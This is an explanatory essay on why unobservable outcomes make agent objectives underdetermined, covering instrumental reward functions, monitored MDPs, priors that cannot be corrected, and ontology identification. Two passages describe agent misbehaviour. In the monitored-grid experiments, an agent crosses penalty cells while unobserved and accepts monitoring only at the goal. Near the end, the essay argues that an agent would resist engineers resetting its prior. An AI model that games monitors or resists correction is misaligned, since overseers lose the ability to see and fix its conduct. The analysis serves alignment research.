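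The affine condition is more restrictive than it seems. Suppose a paperclip is split into two halves, one behind each of two windows. Each half is red or blue, and the halves fit together only if their colours match. Opening either window destroys the half behind the other. If the agent thinks that both halves are red or both are blue, with equal probability, it expects to see red half the time whichever window it opens. It expects the same if it is sure that the colours differ but thinks each half is equally likely to be the red one. The two beliefs are therefore the same instrumental state, because no experiment can tell them apart. Under the affine condition, a reward of 1 for matching colours and 0 for different ones would make that state worth both 1 and 0, so no instrumental reward function can count the paperclip only when its halves match.

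The second definition starts from an experiment. It consists of a policy π that is certain to stop eventually in every environment, and a bounded score r(h) for the record h that the policy produces. The reward is the average score:

R(μ) = E[r(h)], where h comes from running π in state μ

Kosoy proves that the two definitions describe the same reward functions. For any reward function that satisfies the first definition, there is an experiment whose average score equals the reward. The score from a single run can be far from the reward, since her construction uses scores between −2 and 2 for rewards between 0 and 1.

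The experiment estimates the reward of the state at its start, so it may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser called Clippy with a box of scrap metal, which it can shape by pulling levers on the outside. Mice run around inside and cause havoc, and the levers make sounds that only hint at what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter and look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. Clippy can therefore look occasionally to learn which levers work, but it must leave the shutter closed most of the time if it wants paperclips to exist.

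Because any world model implies predictions about experiments, an instrumental reward function applies to every model the agent might adopt. The engineer still has to find an experiment and a score that measure paperclips. Kosoy suggests starting with a reward function for one model and extending it to all instrumental states, perhaps by choosing the extension with the shortest description, but leaves this for future research.

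### What the regret bound promises

Kosoy also proves that an agent can learn to do well under such a reward in a simplified setting, where the agent always sees which state it is in but may not know what that state is worth. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to weigh some balls to find out whether gold is heavier.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the reward of any state by an experiment whose average length stays below some limit t. Finally, it assumes that there are no traps, meaning mistakes that permanently lower what the agent can achieve. Let γ be the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward, so that a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. Kosoy shows that there are policies whose average regret per step shrinks towards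 zero as γ approaches 1. Apart from a logarithmic factor, her upper bound is proportional to the cube root of

(τ + t) × (D₁ + 1) × (D₂ + 1) × (1 − γ)

where τ measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run, and D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are.

If the agent looks 1,000 times further ahead, so that 1 − γ is 1,000 times smaller, the bound falls by a factor of about 10. For rewards that the agent sees at every step, the corresponding bound scales with the square root of 1 − γ and would fall by a factor of about 32. The guarantee is an average over the prior and applies to very patient agents, so it doesn't ensure good results in every environment or within a given number of steps.

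### What this means for the sealed probe

H1 and H2 are observationally equivalent, so once the probe has gone, the world with 100 paperclips beyond the horizon and the world with none are the same instrumental state, and R assigns them the same number. As with a utility function defined on histories, whether the agent launches the probe depends only on that number, not on the probability the agent assigns to H1.

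The engineer can't even choose the number freely. Suppose the agent could also throw its wire into a furnace, and that everything it could examine afterwards, including the bench and the empty wire rack, would look the same as after a launch. An instrumental reward function would have to value the launch and the furnace equally. Kosoy also describes *semi-instrumental* reward functions, which may depend on the history as well. These can give the two different values, and one of them could give 30 to the launch, as u′ does. But she notes that any policy is optimal for any prior under some semi-instrumental function, so the wider definition hardly limits what counts as a goal.

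With a utility function defined on programs, such as Mennen's, the choice does depend on *p*. An agent that faced the same choice every day at *p* = 0.3 would average 7 fewer paperclips a day than an informed agent, and experience would never reduce the shortfall.

Kosoy discusses this trade-off using the example of an agent's own death. A bodyguard robot might sensibly block a bullet with its body, even though it will never observe whether the person lived. If every state after the robot's destruction produces the same blank observation forever, those states all have the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the ones in which the person survives. She says that giving up learnability would allow unobservable rewards and solve the problem "at a high cost". Another possible solution is an outside advisor who knows when self-sacrifice is worthwhile.

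The comparison between the probe and the Flying Spaghetti Monster seems unfair, because Yudkowsky's argument about the spaceship gives a reason to believe in the probe, while nothing we know suggests that the monster exists. Kosoy's framework excludes both because no experiment could reveal either, whether or not the evidence supports believing in them.

A small change to the example lets the agent's rewards depend on the first probe again. If the agent has a second probe that it could send with a return capsule, H1 and H2 predict different results for that experiment. They are therefore different states and can have different rewards, even if the agent never sends the capsule.

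### A monitor between the agent and its reward

A group mostly at the University of Alberta has built and tested simple agents for settings where rewards exist whether or not the agent sees them. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which the agent sees the present state, takes an action and gets a reward, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The paper adds a second process, the *monitor*, which has its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the monitor either passes on the environment's reward or sends the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". The agent's task is to maximise the total of the environment's rewards and the monitor's, including the rewards it never sees. Unseen rewards count because, for example, a household robot that spills water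 while its owner is out has still done something bad.

The obvious ways of handling ⊥ fail. In one example, an agent moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C. Its reward is −10 for going from B to A and 2 for coming back, and −1 for going from B to C and 1 for coming back. The agent can ask to see its reward without penalty. If it treats ⊥ as 0, it will go from B to A without asking and ask on the way back, so each round trip will appear to earn 2 when it actually loses 8.

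Parisi and colleagues compared five versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The agents had to reach a goal worth 1 on a grid of nine cells. In the Simple grid, an agent could give up 0.2 of reward to see its reward for a step. The Penalty grid also had cells where the agent lost 10 on entering. In the Button grid, the agent had to press a button in one cell to turn a reward monitor on or off, and lost 0.2 for every step the monitor was on. Each version learned for 10,000 steps and reached the same policy in all 100 runs.

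| How the agent handles ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skips that step when learning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keeps separate values for environment and monitor, and adds them | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Keeps separate values, and puts the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fills in a learned estimate of the reward | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

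The agent that counted ⊥ as 0 crossed the penalty cells unmonitored, then accepted the monitoring fee at the goal so that its success would be observed. A paperclip agent would do the same if it counted only the paperclips on camera. The agent that skipped unobserved steps never learned how to act without the monitor. In the Button grid, the third agent added the two sets of values and kept bumping into a wall in one corner, because one set favoured the safe route and the other favoured crossing the penalty cells to stop the monitoring fee sooner. The fourth never switched the monitor off, because pressing the button did not bring it closer to the goal.

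The fifth agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each cell, and used that average whenever the monitor did not report the reward. It learned more slowly than an agent that always saw its rewards, taking up to twice as long when the rewards were noisy. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, the monitor never reports a false reward, and every reward is visible under some circumstances. The closed box meets the last condition, but the sealed probe does not.

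### Rewards that are never shown

If some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, several reward functions fit everything it could observe. The problem is *unsolvable* if no single policy is optimal for all of them. For such problems, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume that every reward it can never observe has its lowest possible value. They call the policy that is optimal under this assumption *minimax-optimal*. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. It therefore takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

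The agent doesn't know in advance which rewards are unobservable. If it were pessimistic from the start, it would avoid actions whose rewards it could have seen with more effort, but if it stayed optimistic, it would keep trying to see rewards that nothing can reveal. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an *observe* episode, it seeks out rewards it has not yet seen. After *n* failed attempts to see a reward, it treats the chance of seeing it on the next attempt as at most 1 − e^(−β/n), where a larger β makes it slower to give up. With β = 3, this limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. In an *optimise* episode, the agent assumes the worst about every reward it still hasn't seen and follows the best policy it has. They prove that the agent is close to minimax-optimal for all but a limited number of steps, and that this number is inversely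 proportional to the smallest chance of seeing an observable reward.

On 48 test problems, the algorithm did better than an earlier one from *Beyond Optimism* (2024) in 43 and about equally well in the other five. In a grid with a treasure chest, a snake and several cells with hidden rewards, the new agent learned to avoid those cells and reach the chest, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The earlier agent kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. The new agent assumes the worst about rewards it cannot observe, which was correct here because the designers had given each of those cells a reward of −10, the lowest possible value. It would have avoided the cells even if they had held treasure.

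In the sealed probe case, this rule keeps the agent at the bench however large *p* is. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) instead compares policies by their worst-case regret. Staying at the bench yields 90 fewer paperclips than launching if H1 is true, while launching yields 10 fewer than staying if H2 is true. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret therefore launches, whatever the value of *p*.

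The results of worst-case rules also depend on which combinations of rewards the engineer considers possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two actions, exactly one of which earns 1 while the other earns 0. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin earns 0.5 on average whichever action earns the 1, and no other policy guarantees as much. If the engineer instead lets each hidden reward be 0 independently of the other, as Kazemipour and colleagues' rule would, both actions have a worst case of 0 and the coin toss has no advantage.

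An agent can also guess hidden rewards from similar visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict rewards for a robot that waters plants. The robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, yet learned to water the plants in the right half almost as well. The problem is formally unsolvable, because no observation rules out a world in which watering plants on the right is bad. The network did well because the designers had used the same rewards on both sides. When they put cacti in the right half and deducted 1 point for watering one, the robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants. In the journal version, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) write that success depends on how the agent represents its surroundings, which rewards it can observe and how the network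 generalises.

To remedy such mistakes, they train 500 reward models from different random starting points, repeatedly draw N of them, and train the policy to raise its average rating from the *k* drawn models that rate it lowest. The ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about 4 times per episode. With *k* = 1 and N = 10, the agent watered that kind about four-fifths less often and watered familiar plants slightly more. This shows that the agent became more cautious about unfamiliar plants, but not that its caution earned it more reward.

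For the probe, this rule gives an answer between expected utility and the pure worst case. Suppose a fraction *p* of the models predict 100 paperclips from a launch and the rest predict none. The worst of ten randomly drawn models predicts 100 only if all ten do, so the launch is worth 100*p*¹⁰. The agent launches when *p* exceeds about 0.79, whereas an expected utility maximiser would launch when *p* exceeds 0.1.

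## Choosing a prior over worlds that look the same

An expected utility maximiser that counts paperclips beyond the horizon launches the probe if *p*, its probability for H1, is above 0.1. An engineer can usually be careless in choosing the starting probability, because the agent will correct a poor choice as it learns. But with the sealed probe, the agent keeps whatever probability the engineer gives it.

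### Why the odds never move

Bayes' rule is simplest when written for odds:

P(H1 | *e*) / P(H2 | *e*) = [P(*e* | H1) / P(*e* | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The first bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 4, and prior odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7. But each possible observation is as probable under H1 as under H2, whatever the agent does, so their likelihood ratio is always 1. An agent that starts with odds of 3 to 7 still has them after a million observations.

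Statisticians call a model *nonidentified* when different values of its parameters predict exactly the same data. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain that data inform us only about the part of the parameters that affects the data. With that part held fixed, our probabilities for the rest are the same after seeing the data as before. They credit the statistician Joseph Kadane with the observation that identification depends on the likelihood function, which describes what each hypothesis predicts, so it is the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians.

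Some Bayesians have therefore seen little to worry about. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote two who call identifiability "a non-issue" in some sense, since a prior that adds up to 1 always yields a well-defined posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that such a prior always makes the analysis possible, but warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data provide no information about some quantities. The probe agent has a well-defined *p* at all times, but it is just the number that the engineer typed in.

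An engineer who only wanted good predictions could avoid the problem by keeping a single member of each set of equivalent parameter values, which Florens and Simoni note can turn a nonidentified model into an identified one. Deleting H2 would leave all the agent's predictions unchanged, but it would also set *p* to 1, and the agent would send the probe. One reason Florens and Simoni give for keeping the redundant values is that the loss function may depend on more than the data can determine. This is true of a utility function that counts paperclips beyond the horizon.

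### Learning about hidden facts indirectly

Evidence cannot change the odds between two hypotheses that predict the same observations, but it can change the probability of a hidden fact when there are several pairs of such hypotheses. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes this as indirect learning, in which evidence about a visible quantity shifts beliefs about a hidden quantity that depends on it in the prior.

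Suppose a survey of the visible sky will show either that matter is evenly spread or that it thins out towards the horizon, and the agent considers these equally likely. The agent assigns a 0.6 probability that the probe will find material if matter is evenly spread, and 0.05 if it thins out. Before the survey, its overall probability is 0.325. Afterwards, the probability either rises to 0.6 and the agent launches the probe, or falls to 0.05 and the agent stays at the bench.

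The survey changed what the agent does, but the agent's engineer chose 0.6 and 0.05, and the survey tested neither. If a second engineer had written 0.08 instead of 0.6, that engineer's agent would see the same evenly spread matter and stay at the bench. In *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, Gustafson describes how unlimited data would still leave a Bayesian with a set of values that the data cannot tell apart and a probability distribution over that set. More data can narrow the set, but the prior still determines how plausible each member is.

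### Agreement about everything observable

Bayesians often answer the charge that priors are arbitrary by pointing out that people who start with different priors come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people see the same growing body of evidence, and neither gives probability 0 to anything the other considers possible. Then each is certain that their probabilities for all future observations will converge.

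The theorem concerns only events that can be described in terms of observations. The two agents give H1 probabilities of 0.09 and 0.11 and agree about everything else. They predict the same observations after every action, so their opinions in the theorem's sense have merged completely before they see anything. The theorem does not cover their disagreement about the paperclips past the horizon.

AIXI's own learning guarantee is narrower still. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that while AIXI follows a policy, its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the truth. But it may never learn what reward other actions would have brought, so it can keep a false belief about something it could easily have checked.

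### Three bits or four

The universal prior promises to take the choice of *p* out of the engineer's hands by calculating it from the lengths of programs. Suppose for simplicity that one program describes each hypothesis. If H1's program is *k* bits longer than H2's, its weight is 2^−*k* times as large, so

*p* = 2^−*k* / (1 + 2^−*k*) = 1 / (1 + 2^*k*)

| Extra bits in H1's program | *p* | Expected paperclips from launching | Choice |
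|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | Launch |
| 3 | 1/9 | 11.1 | Launch |
| 4 | 1/17 | 5.9 | Stay at the bench |

The second and third rows differ by a single bit. A larger payoff only slightly moves the point where the agent's choice changes, because each extra bit halves the odds. If the probe could make 1,000 paperclips under H1, the agent would launch with 6 extra bits and stay at the bench with 7.

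Program length depends on the programming language, or reference machine, even among languages that can describe every computable world. In one such language, an instruction might apply to all of space unless the programmer adds a limit, so H2 needs extra code to specify where space ends. In another, every instruction might apply only within a built-in boundary unless extra code extends it, which makes H1 the longer program.

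Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. A *compiler* is a program that lets one machine run programs written for another. Putting the compiler at the front of a program translates it, so the shortest translation is longer than the original by at most the length of the compiler. This is a good answer for prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that when the universal prior is used to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant, and a fixed number of extra mistakes matters little to a predictor that runs for long enough.

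Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is less satisfied. He imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. That estimate is reasonable on some contorted reference machine with Bigfoot-next-door built into its language. Matolcsi accepts that unlimited evidence would make the estimates from different machines agree, but he has to decide now whether to go next door. He could at least open the door to check, whereas even unlimited evidence would not reduce the constant's effect on the relative probabilities of H1 and H2, and a one-bit difference in the constant can change the agent's choice.

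Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a most natural universal machine. He considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, based on the length of the compiler, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. No such distribution exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that have short compilers to and from some standard machine, but somebody then has to choose the standard machine.

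### Priors that make an agent obey or stop caring

Leike and Hutter also show how much damage a bad choice of machine can do. Their first construction, the *indifference prior*, is for an AIXI with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The bad machine uses the first *m* bits of every program to decide which of the agent's actions to change. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one before running the rest of the program. All *m*-bit lists are equally long, so they have equal weight. For every program in which action 0 brings a reward, there is another with the same weight in which action 1 does. Averaged over the lists, the agent's actions make no difference to its expected reward, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how the engineer told it to break ties.

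The second construction is the *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy the engineer likes. Let π be a computable policy and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, the weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. They then build a new mixture,

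ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight in ξ′, so it counts as a universal mixture. (Its weights may add up to less than 1.)

ν and ξ give the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). The value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, so the value does too. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is the true environment, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will therefore stick to π if it has followed π so far and the value of π under ξ is more than ε.

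Let ε = 0.01, and let π be the policy of always pulling the left of two levers, for an average reward of 0.1. Suppose that ξ predicts a reward of 1 for each pull of the right lever. The agent gives about 99% of its weight to the environment in which touching the right lever leads to zero reward forever, so it values the right lever at about 0.0099 and the left at 0.1, and always pulls the left. One pull of the right lever would show whether this environment is the real one, but the agent calculates that the risk is too great. If the left lever's reward fell almost to zero, the agent would have little to lose and might try the right one.

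An indifference machine can need up to *m* extra bits to run an ordinary program, by Leike and Hutter's upper bound. They call it unnatural because its shortest programs are therefore longer than the agent's lifetime in steps. The dogmatic machine needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 for ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on an ordinary machine requires a compiler that contains a description of π, but this description is short for a policy such as "do nothing". Requiring short compilers would thus exclude the indifference prior for long-lived agents much more readily than a dogmatic prior for a simple policy.

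These results weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal, because AIXI is guaranteed the best average performance only when the average is weighted by its own prior. We can choose a universal prior under which doing nothing comes as close as we like to the best possible average. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

There are exceptions. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats about the distant future don't affect its choices. Dogmatic priors also stop controlling the agent's behaviour in a class of Markov decision processes where it can always return to any state, provided that it becomes more and more far-sighted. An engineer can also add exploration that doesn't depend on the agent's expectations, though Leike and Hutter point out that the agent will then take some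 actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous.

None of these remedies works for hidden paperclips. Suppose an agent with *p* = 0.3 also considers a hypothesis H3, in which 1,000 paperclips already exist past the horizon and the probe destroys them without making any. If the agent moves probability *w* from H2 to H3, the expected gain from launching instead of staying at the bench is 20 − 1,000*w* paperclips. The agent stays at the bench once *w* reaches 0.02. Forced exploration would expose the false threat in the lever example on the first pull, but forcing this agent to launch a hundred probes would not change the probability it gives H3.

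### Laws without exceptions

So far we have treated H1 and H2 as two arbitrary programs, with no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky's argument in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* gives a reason to expect H1 to be shorter.

He imagines sending a photon towards the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Eventually, the expansion of the universe will put it permanently out of reach. If it vanished at that moment, it would violate the conservation of energy, and the laws of physics would need an extra clause saying that photons disappear when one particular observer can no longer reach them. A theory without that clause is shorter and fits the evidence equally well.

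H1 contains far more stuff, but Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't make it less simple, because the universal prior measures the length of the program and ignores the memory and time needed to run it. Once a program contains the equations for one galaxy, a billion more galaxies add nothing to its length. He notes that the known universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a rule that penalised size would have a poor record.

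Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of belief in things nobody can see. We believe in an *implied invisible* because it follows from general laws that we have tested elsewhere. An *additional invisible* is an extra event or law with no such support, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster eating the photon. On his account, we assign a probability to the general laws and infer the photon's survival from them, rather than assigning its survival a probability directly.

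This is the indirect learning described above, with program length linking visible facts to hidden ones. If ending space at the horizon takes 20 extra bits of code, the odds are about a million to one in favour of H1, and the agent launches. Even one extra bit would give *p* = 2/3. The case where H1 is 4 bits longer arises only in a language where space stops at the horizon by default.

Switching to another language can change each program's length by at most the length of a compiler. H1's program, which is 20 bits shorter, is therefore certain to remain shorter if the compilers in the two directions total less than 20 bits. Most compilers are much longer than that, so the guarantee covers few pairs of languages. In practice, though, it is hard to think of a language that people designed for some other purpose in which "everywhere up to a horizon centred on this agent" is shorter than "everywhere".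 Such a language would need to be contrived in much the same way as Matolcsi's Bigfoot machine.

The argument supports continued space more firmly than it supports the 100 paperclips. Yudkowsky says that extra matter counts against a theory if the theory has to specify exactly where the matter is. The laws of physics imply that there is something past the horizon, but not that the probe will land near iron. To estimate the chance of that, the agent has to rely on how often similar places have iron in the regions it has seen. If only one in twenty does, the launch is worth about 5 paperclips even when the agent is sure that space continues, so the agent stays at the bench.

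Yudkowsky also concedes that his principle can fail in exotic cases, such as demons who will secretly torture an astronomical number of victims if somebody says a certain word. The demons are an additional invisible with a tiny prior probability, but enough victims can outweigh that low probability. An agent whose utility has no upper limit could face the same problem with paperclips.

### Charging for running time

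The rule that only code counts is itself a choice. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, which also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In a simplified version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for *t* steps has the weight

2^−ℓ / *t*

so that doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit.

Suppose again that H2 needs 20 extra bits to end space at the horizon. H1's program also has to compute everything beyond the horizon, and we can assume its running time is proportional to the volume of space it computes. If space extends to 10 times the distance of the horizon, the volume is 1,000 times as large.

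| How far space extends under H1 | Running time compared with H2 | *p* with the speed prior | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the horizon distance | 1,000 times | 0.999 | Launch |
| 100 times | 1 million times | 0.51 | Launch |
| 1,000 times | 1 billion times | 0.001 | Stay at the bench |

With the universal prior, *p* is about 0.999999 in all three rows. The evidence, the laws and the language are the same under both priors, so changing what the prior penalises is enough to reverse the last choice. The numbers are less extreme if the agent also considers programs that compute only the probe's immediate surroundings, because these programs run quickly and still contain the probe's paperclips, though they need extra code to follow the probe.

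Yudkowsky's historical point tells against some uses of a speed prior. Somebody who had been confident that no galaxies existed beyond our own would have been wrong. But a program can also save time by computing distant galaxies only when somebody builds a telescope good enough to see them. That program would have predicted every astronomical discovery correctly, so the discoveries are no evidence against it. (Such programs also make it harder to say which paperclips a world contains, which the next section takes up.)

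Engineers have a strong practical reason to use the speed prior. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and any workable approximation has to limit how long it runs each candidate program. An engineer who drops slow programs to save computing time could remove most of the worlds in which anything exists beyond the horizon, and may believe that the only effect is to make the agent's predictions a little rougher.

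### Weights as degrees of caring

If evidence can't correct the prior and no machine or cost measure is uniquely right, perhaps *p* was never a belief about the facts. Wei Dai (2009), in the LessWrong post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four things that the weights on possible worlds might represent:

- how likely each world is to be the only real one
- how likely we are to be in each world, if all of them are real
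- how real each world is
- how much we care about each world, if all of them are real

Dai finds the same problem in all four readings. Before we have observed anything, the weights ought to express total ignorance, but any set of weights contains information. Someone who looked at a universal prior could work out which reference machine produced it, and Dai asks where that information came from. Saying that evolution gave us a sensible prior doesn't help, because evolution's own "prior" would have the same problem. He leans towards the fourth reading because we are used to the idea that values can be arbitrary.

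If the H1 world and the H2 world both exist, and the agent cares about them with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted utility of launching is still 30 and that of staying is still 10. The agent therefore launches, as it would if the weights were probabilities.

Dai connects this reading with *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent keeps its original weights after an observation and follows whichever rule for turning observations into actions is best according to those weights. Suppose the agent sees a blue sky. Its action on seeing blue has no effect in worlds where it would have seen a red sky, so those worlds don't affect its choice, even though it cares about them as much as before. This usually leads to the same choices as Bayesian updating. Keeping the weights fixed makes sense on this reading, since seeing a blue sky is no reason to care less about people under a red one.

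On this view, the prior is part of the objective. The engineers who chose 0.09 and 0.11 gave their two agents different goals, rather than the same goal and different beliefs, and no fact about the far side of the horizon makes one agent right.

This would preserve the claim that the objective determines what the agent does, but only by adding weights that nobody specified. The instruction was just to bring about as many paperclips as possible. If both worlds are real, its most literal reading counts every paperclip equally, giving 100 for the launch and 20 for staying, as if *p* were 0.5. But equal weights aren't available in general because, as Dai notes, there are too many possible worlds for all of them to have the same weight. The engineer has to favour some worlds over others, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

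Commenters on Dai's post worried more generally that if weights are a matter of taste, a creationist and an atheist merely have different tastes, and anyone could adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answers that people can't choose their weights, just as they can't choose to assign infinite utility to everything. Someone who already cares about the less pleasant worlds will want to make decisions that go well there too. He asks the critic to imagine a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If the critic would not then put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai argues, he already cares more about simple worlds.

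The critic responded that wishful thinking had failed when he tried it, and that his memories all point to a world that behaves as the simplicity prior predicts. This is a fair reason to distrust a wishful prior about lottery tickets, because someone who loses finds out. But it doesn't apply to the probe, where a wishful prior and a gloomy one predict the same experiences after any given action.

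Matolcsi's Bigfoot example is a reason not to treat every prior as a preference. He doesn't think that giving Bigfoot a 50% chance of existing is like preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and few people would. He suggests that for ordinary questions we define probabilities by bets on things we value for their own sake. For example, suppose a happy planet could appear far away either if hyperinflation occurs or if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.10. If we have no preference between the two, our probability of hyperinflation is 10%. He admits that this definition fails for some abstract questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, where it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside or outside it.

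A bet on H1 has a similar flaw. If the prize were 50 paperclips on the bench, their arrival would reveal that H1 was true, and the two hypotheses would no longer be observationally equivalent. The prize therefore has to be hidden too, so nobody can ever collect it, and the bet reflects only how much the bettor wants there to be paperclips in one kind of world compared with the other. It seems right to call *p* a belief when someone could check the facts, since observations will expose a bad one, but when nobody could check them, there is very little difference between believing and caring.

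An engineer should ask a physicist whether space continues past the horizon if *p* is a belief, but should ask whoever wanted the paperclips if *p* is a degree of caring. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to start with the physicist, but the physicist's answer also rests on a preference for laws without exceptions, and no experiment will test whether the laws hold past the horizon.

The agent will defend its prior as it defends its utility function. With *p* = 0.3, it expects 30 paperclips if its engineers leave it alone. If they are about to reset *p* to 0.05, it expects its future self to stay at the bench and make 10, so it would give up almost 20 paperclips to stop them. The engineers can't persuade it to change *p* either, because anything they tell it is another observation that is equally likely under H1 and H2.

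## Finding the paperclips inside a world model

After an engineer has set each program's weight, the agent still has to count the paperclips in each one. The probe example stipulates that launching is worth 100 under H1. But no part of a program is labelled "paperclip", so the engineer has to supply an *identification rule* for deciding which parts of a world model count as paperclips. Mennen's utility function U(q, a₁…a_m) is then the number of paperclips, counted by this rule, when program q runs with those actions. AIXI's reward needs no such rule because its engineers know the format in which the reward arrives.

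### Two programs with the same output

Suppose an engineer is certain that space continues past the horizon and that the probe will find material there. Two programs are consistent with this belief. The *full* program computes all of space, including the place where the probe lands and bends its wire into 100 paperclips. The *trimmed* program uses the same laws but computes only what can still affect the agent's observations, so it deletes the probe from memory when the probe reaches the horizon. The two programs give identical outputs for every course of action.

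The engineer's identification rule scans a program's memory at the end of the run and counts the paperclip-shaped pieces of metal it finds there.

| | Full program | Trimmed program |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips in view | 10 | 10 |
| Launch the probe | 100 | 0 |

These are the numbers from the original example, although the engineer no longer has any doubt about what lies past the horizon. The agent launches if the full program has more than a tenth of the weight. (Which program gets more weight depends on the prior, and a speed prior favours the trimmed one.)

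The engineer might try to fix the rule by making it ignore the deletion step and count what the laws would otherwise have produced. The rule would then return 100 for the trimmed program. But the same code also describes H2, a world in which things really do stop existing at the horizon, and for that world the engineer wants 0. A rule that looks only at the code and the actions must return the same number for both. So besides being hard to write, the rule here needs information that the code doesn't contain.

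Scanning can also fail on the full program. To save memory, the program might store the shape of one paperclip and a list of 100 positions. A rule that looks for complete shapes would then find only one paperclip, and the agent would stay at the bench. The program might also compute the landing site in small pieces and never hold a whole paperclip in memory. An engineer who knew the storage format could allow for either case, but the universal prior gives weight to programs in every format.

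### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital, works through the same difficulty for an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. (An *ontology* is the set of things that a model treats the world as made of.) The article uses diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also assumes the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals, so that specifying the goal is the only problem. Even then, we may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and if we do, we may not know how the agent's model represents it.

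The article starts from AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. We can interpret such a program's output because it has to match the bits from the agent's webcam. But Arbital claims that no general rule can turn an arbitrary program that predicts those bits into a statement about carbon atoms. One successful program might simulate a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and starts predicting the webcam's output. To find the diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, locate the civilisation and find the concept of diamond in its thoughts. Even then, the civilisation would need to have already worked out how much diamond there was. The article doesn't prove that no general rule exists, but the trimmed program supports the claim for anything past the horizon.

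An engineer could avoid arbitrary programs by fixing the format of the agent's hypotheses in advance. Arbital calls one such agent AIXI-atomic. Every hypothesis it considers is a universe of classical atoms, as a physicist might have described them before the nucleus was discovered. Each atom has a type number, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The identification rule is then easy to write. It counts the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. A fixed format would also help with the probe, because a hypothesis that had to list every atom in the universe could not leave out the landing site to save time.

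AIXI-atomic can only consider worlds made of classical atoms, and our universe isn't one. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. Arbital points out that the agent would behave in exactly the same way if it believed in quarks but gave every universe made of them the same utility.

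A fixed rule for identifying diamonds in an agent's world model could break even without new physics. A practical agent would think about an aeroplane's wings when working on aerodynamics and about its atoms when working on chemistry. According to the article, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks.

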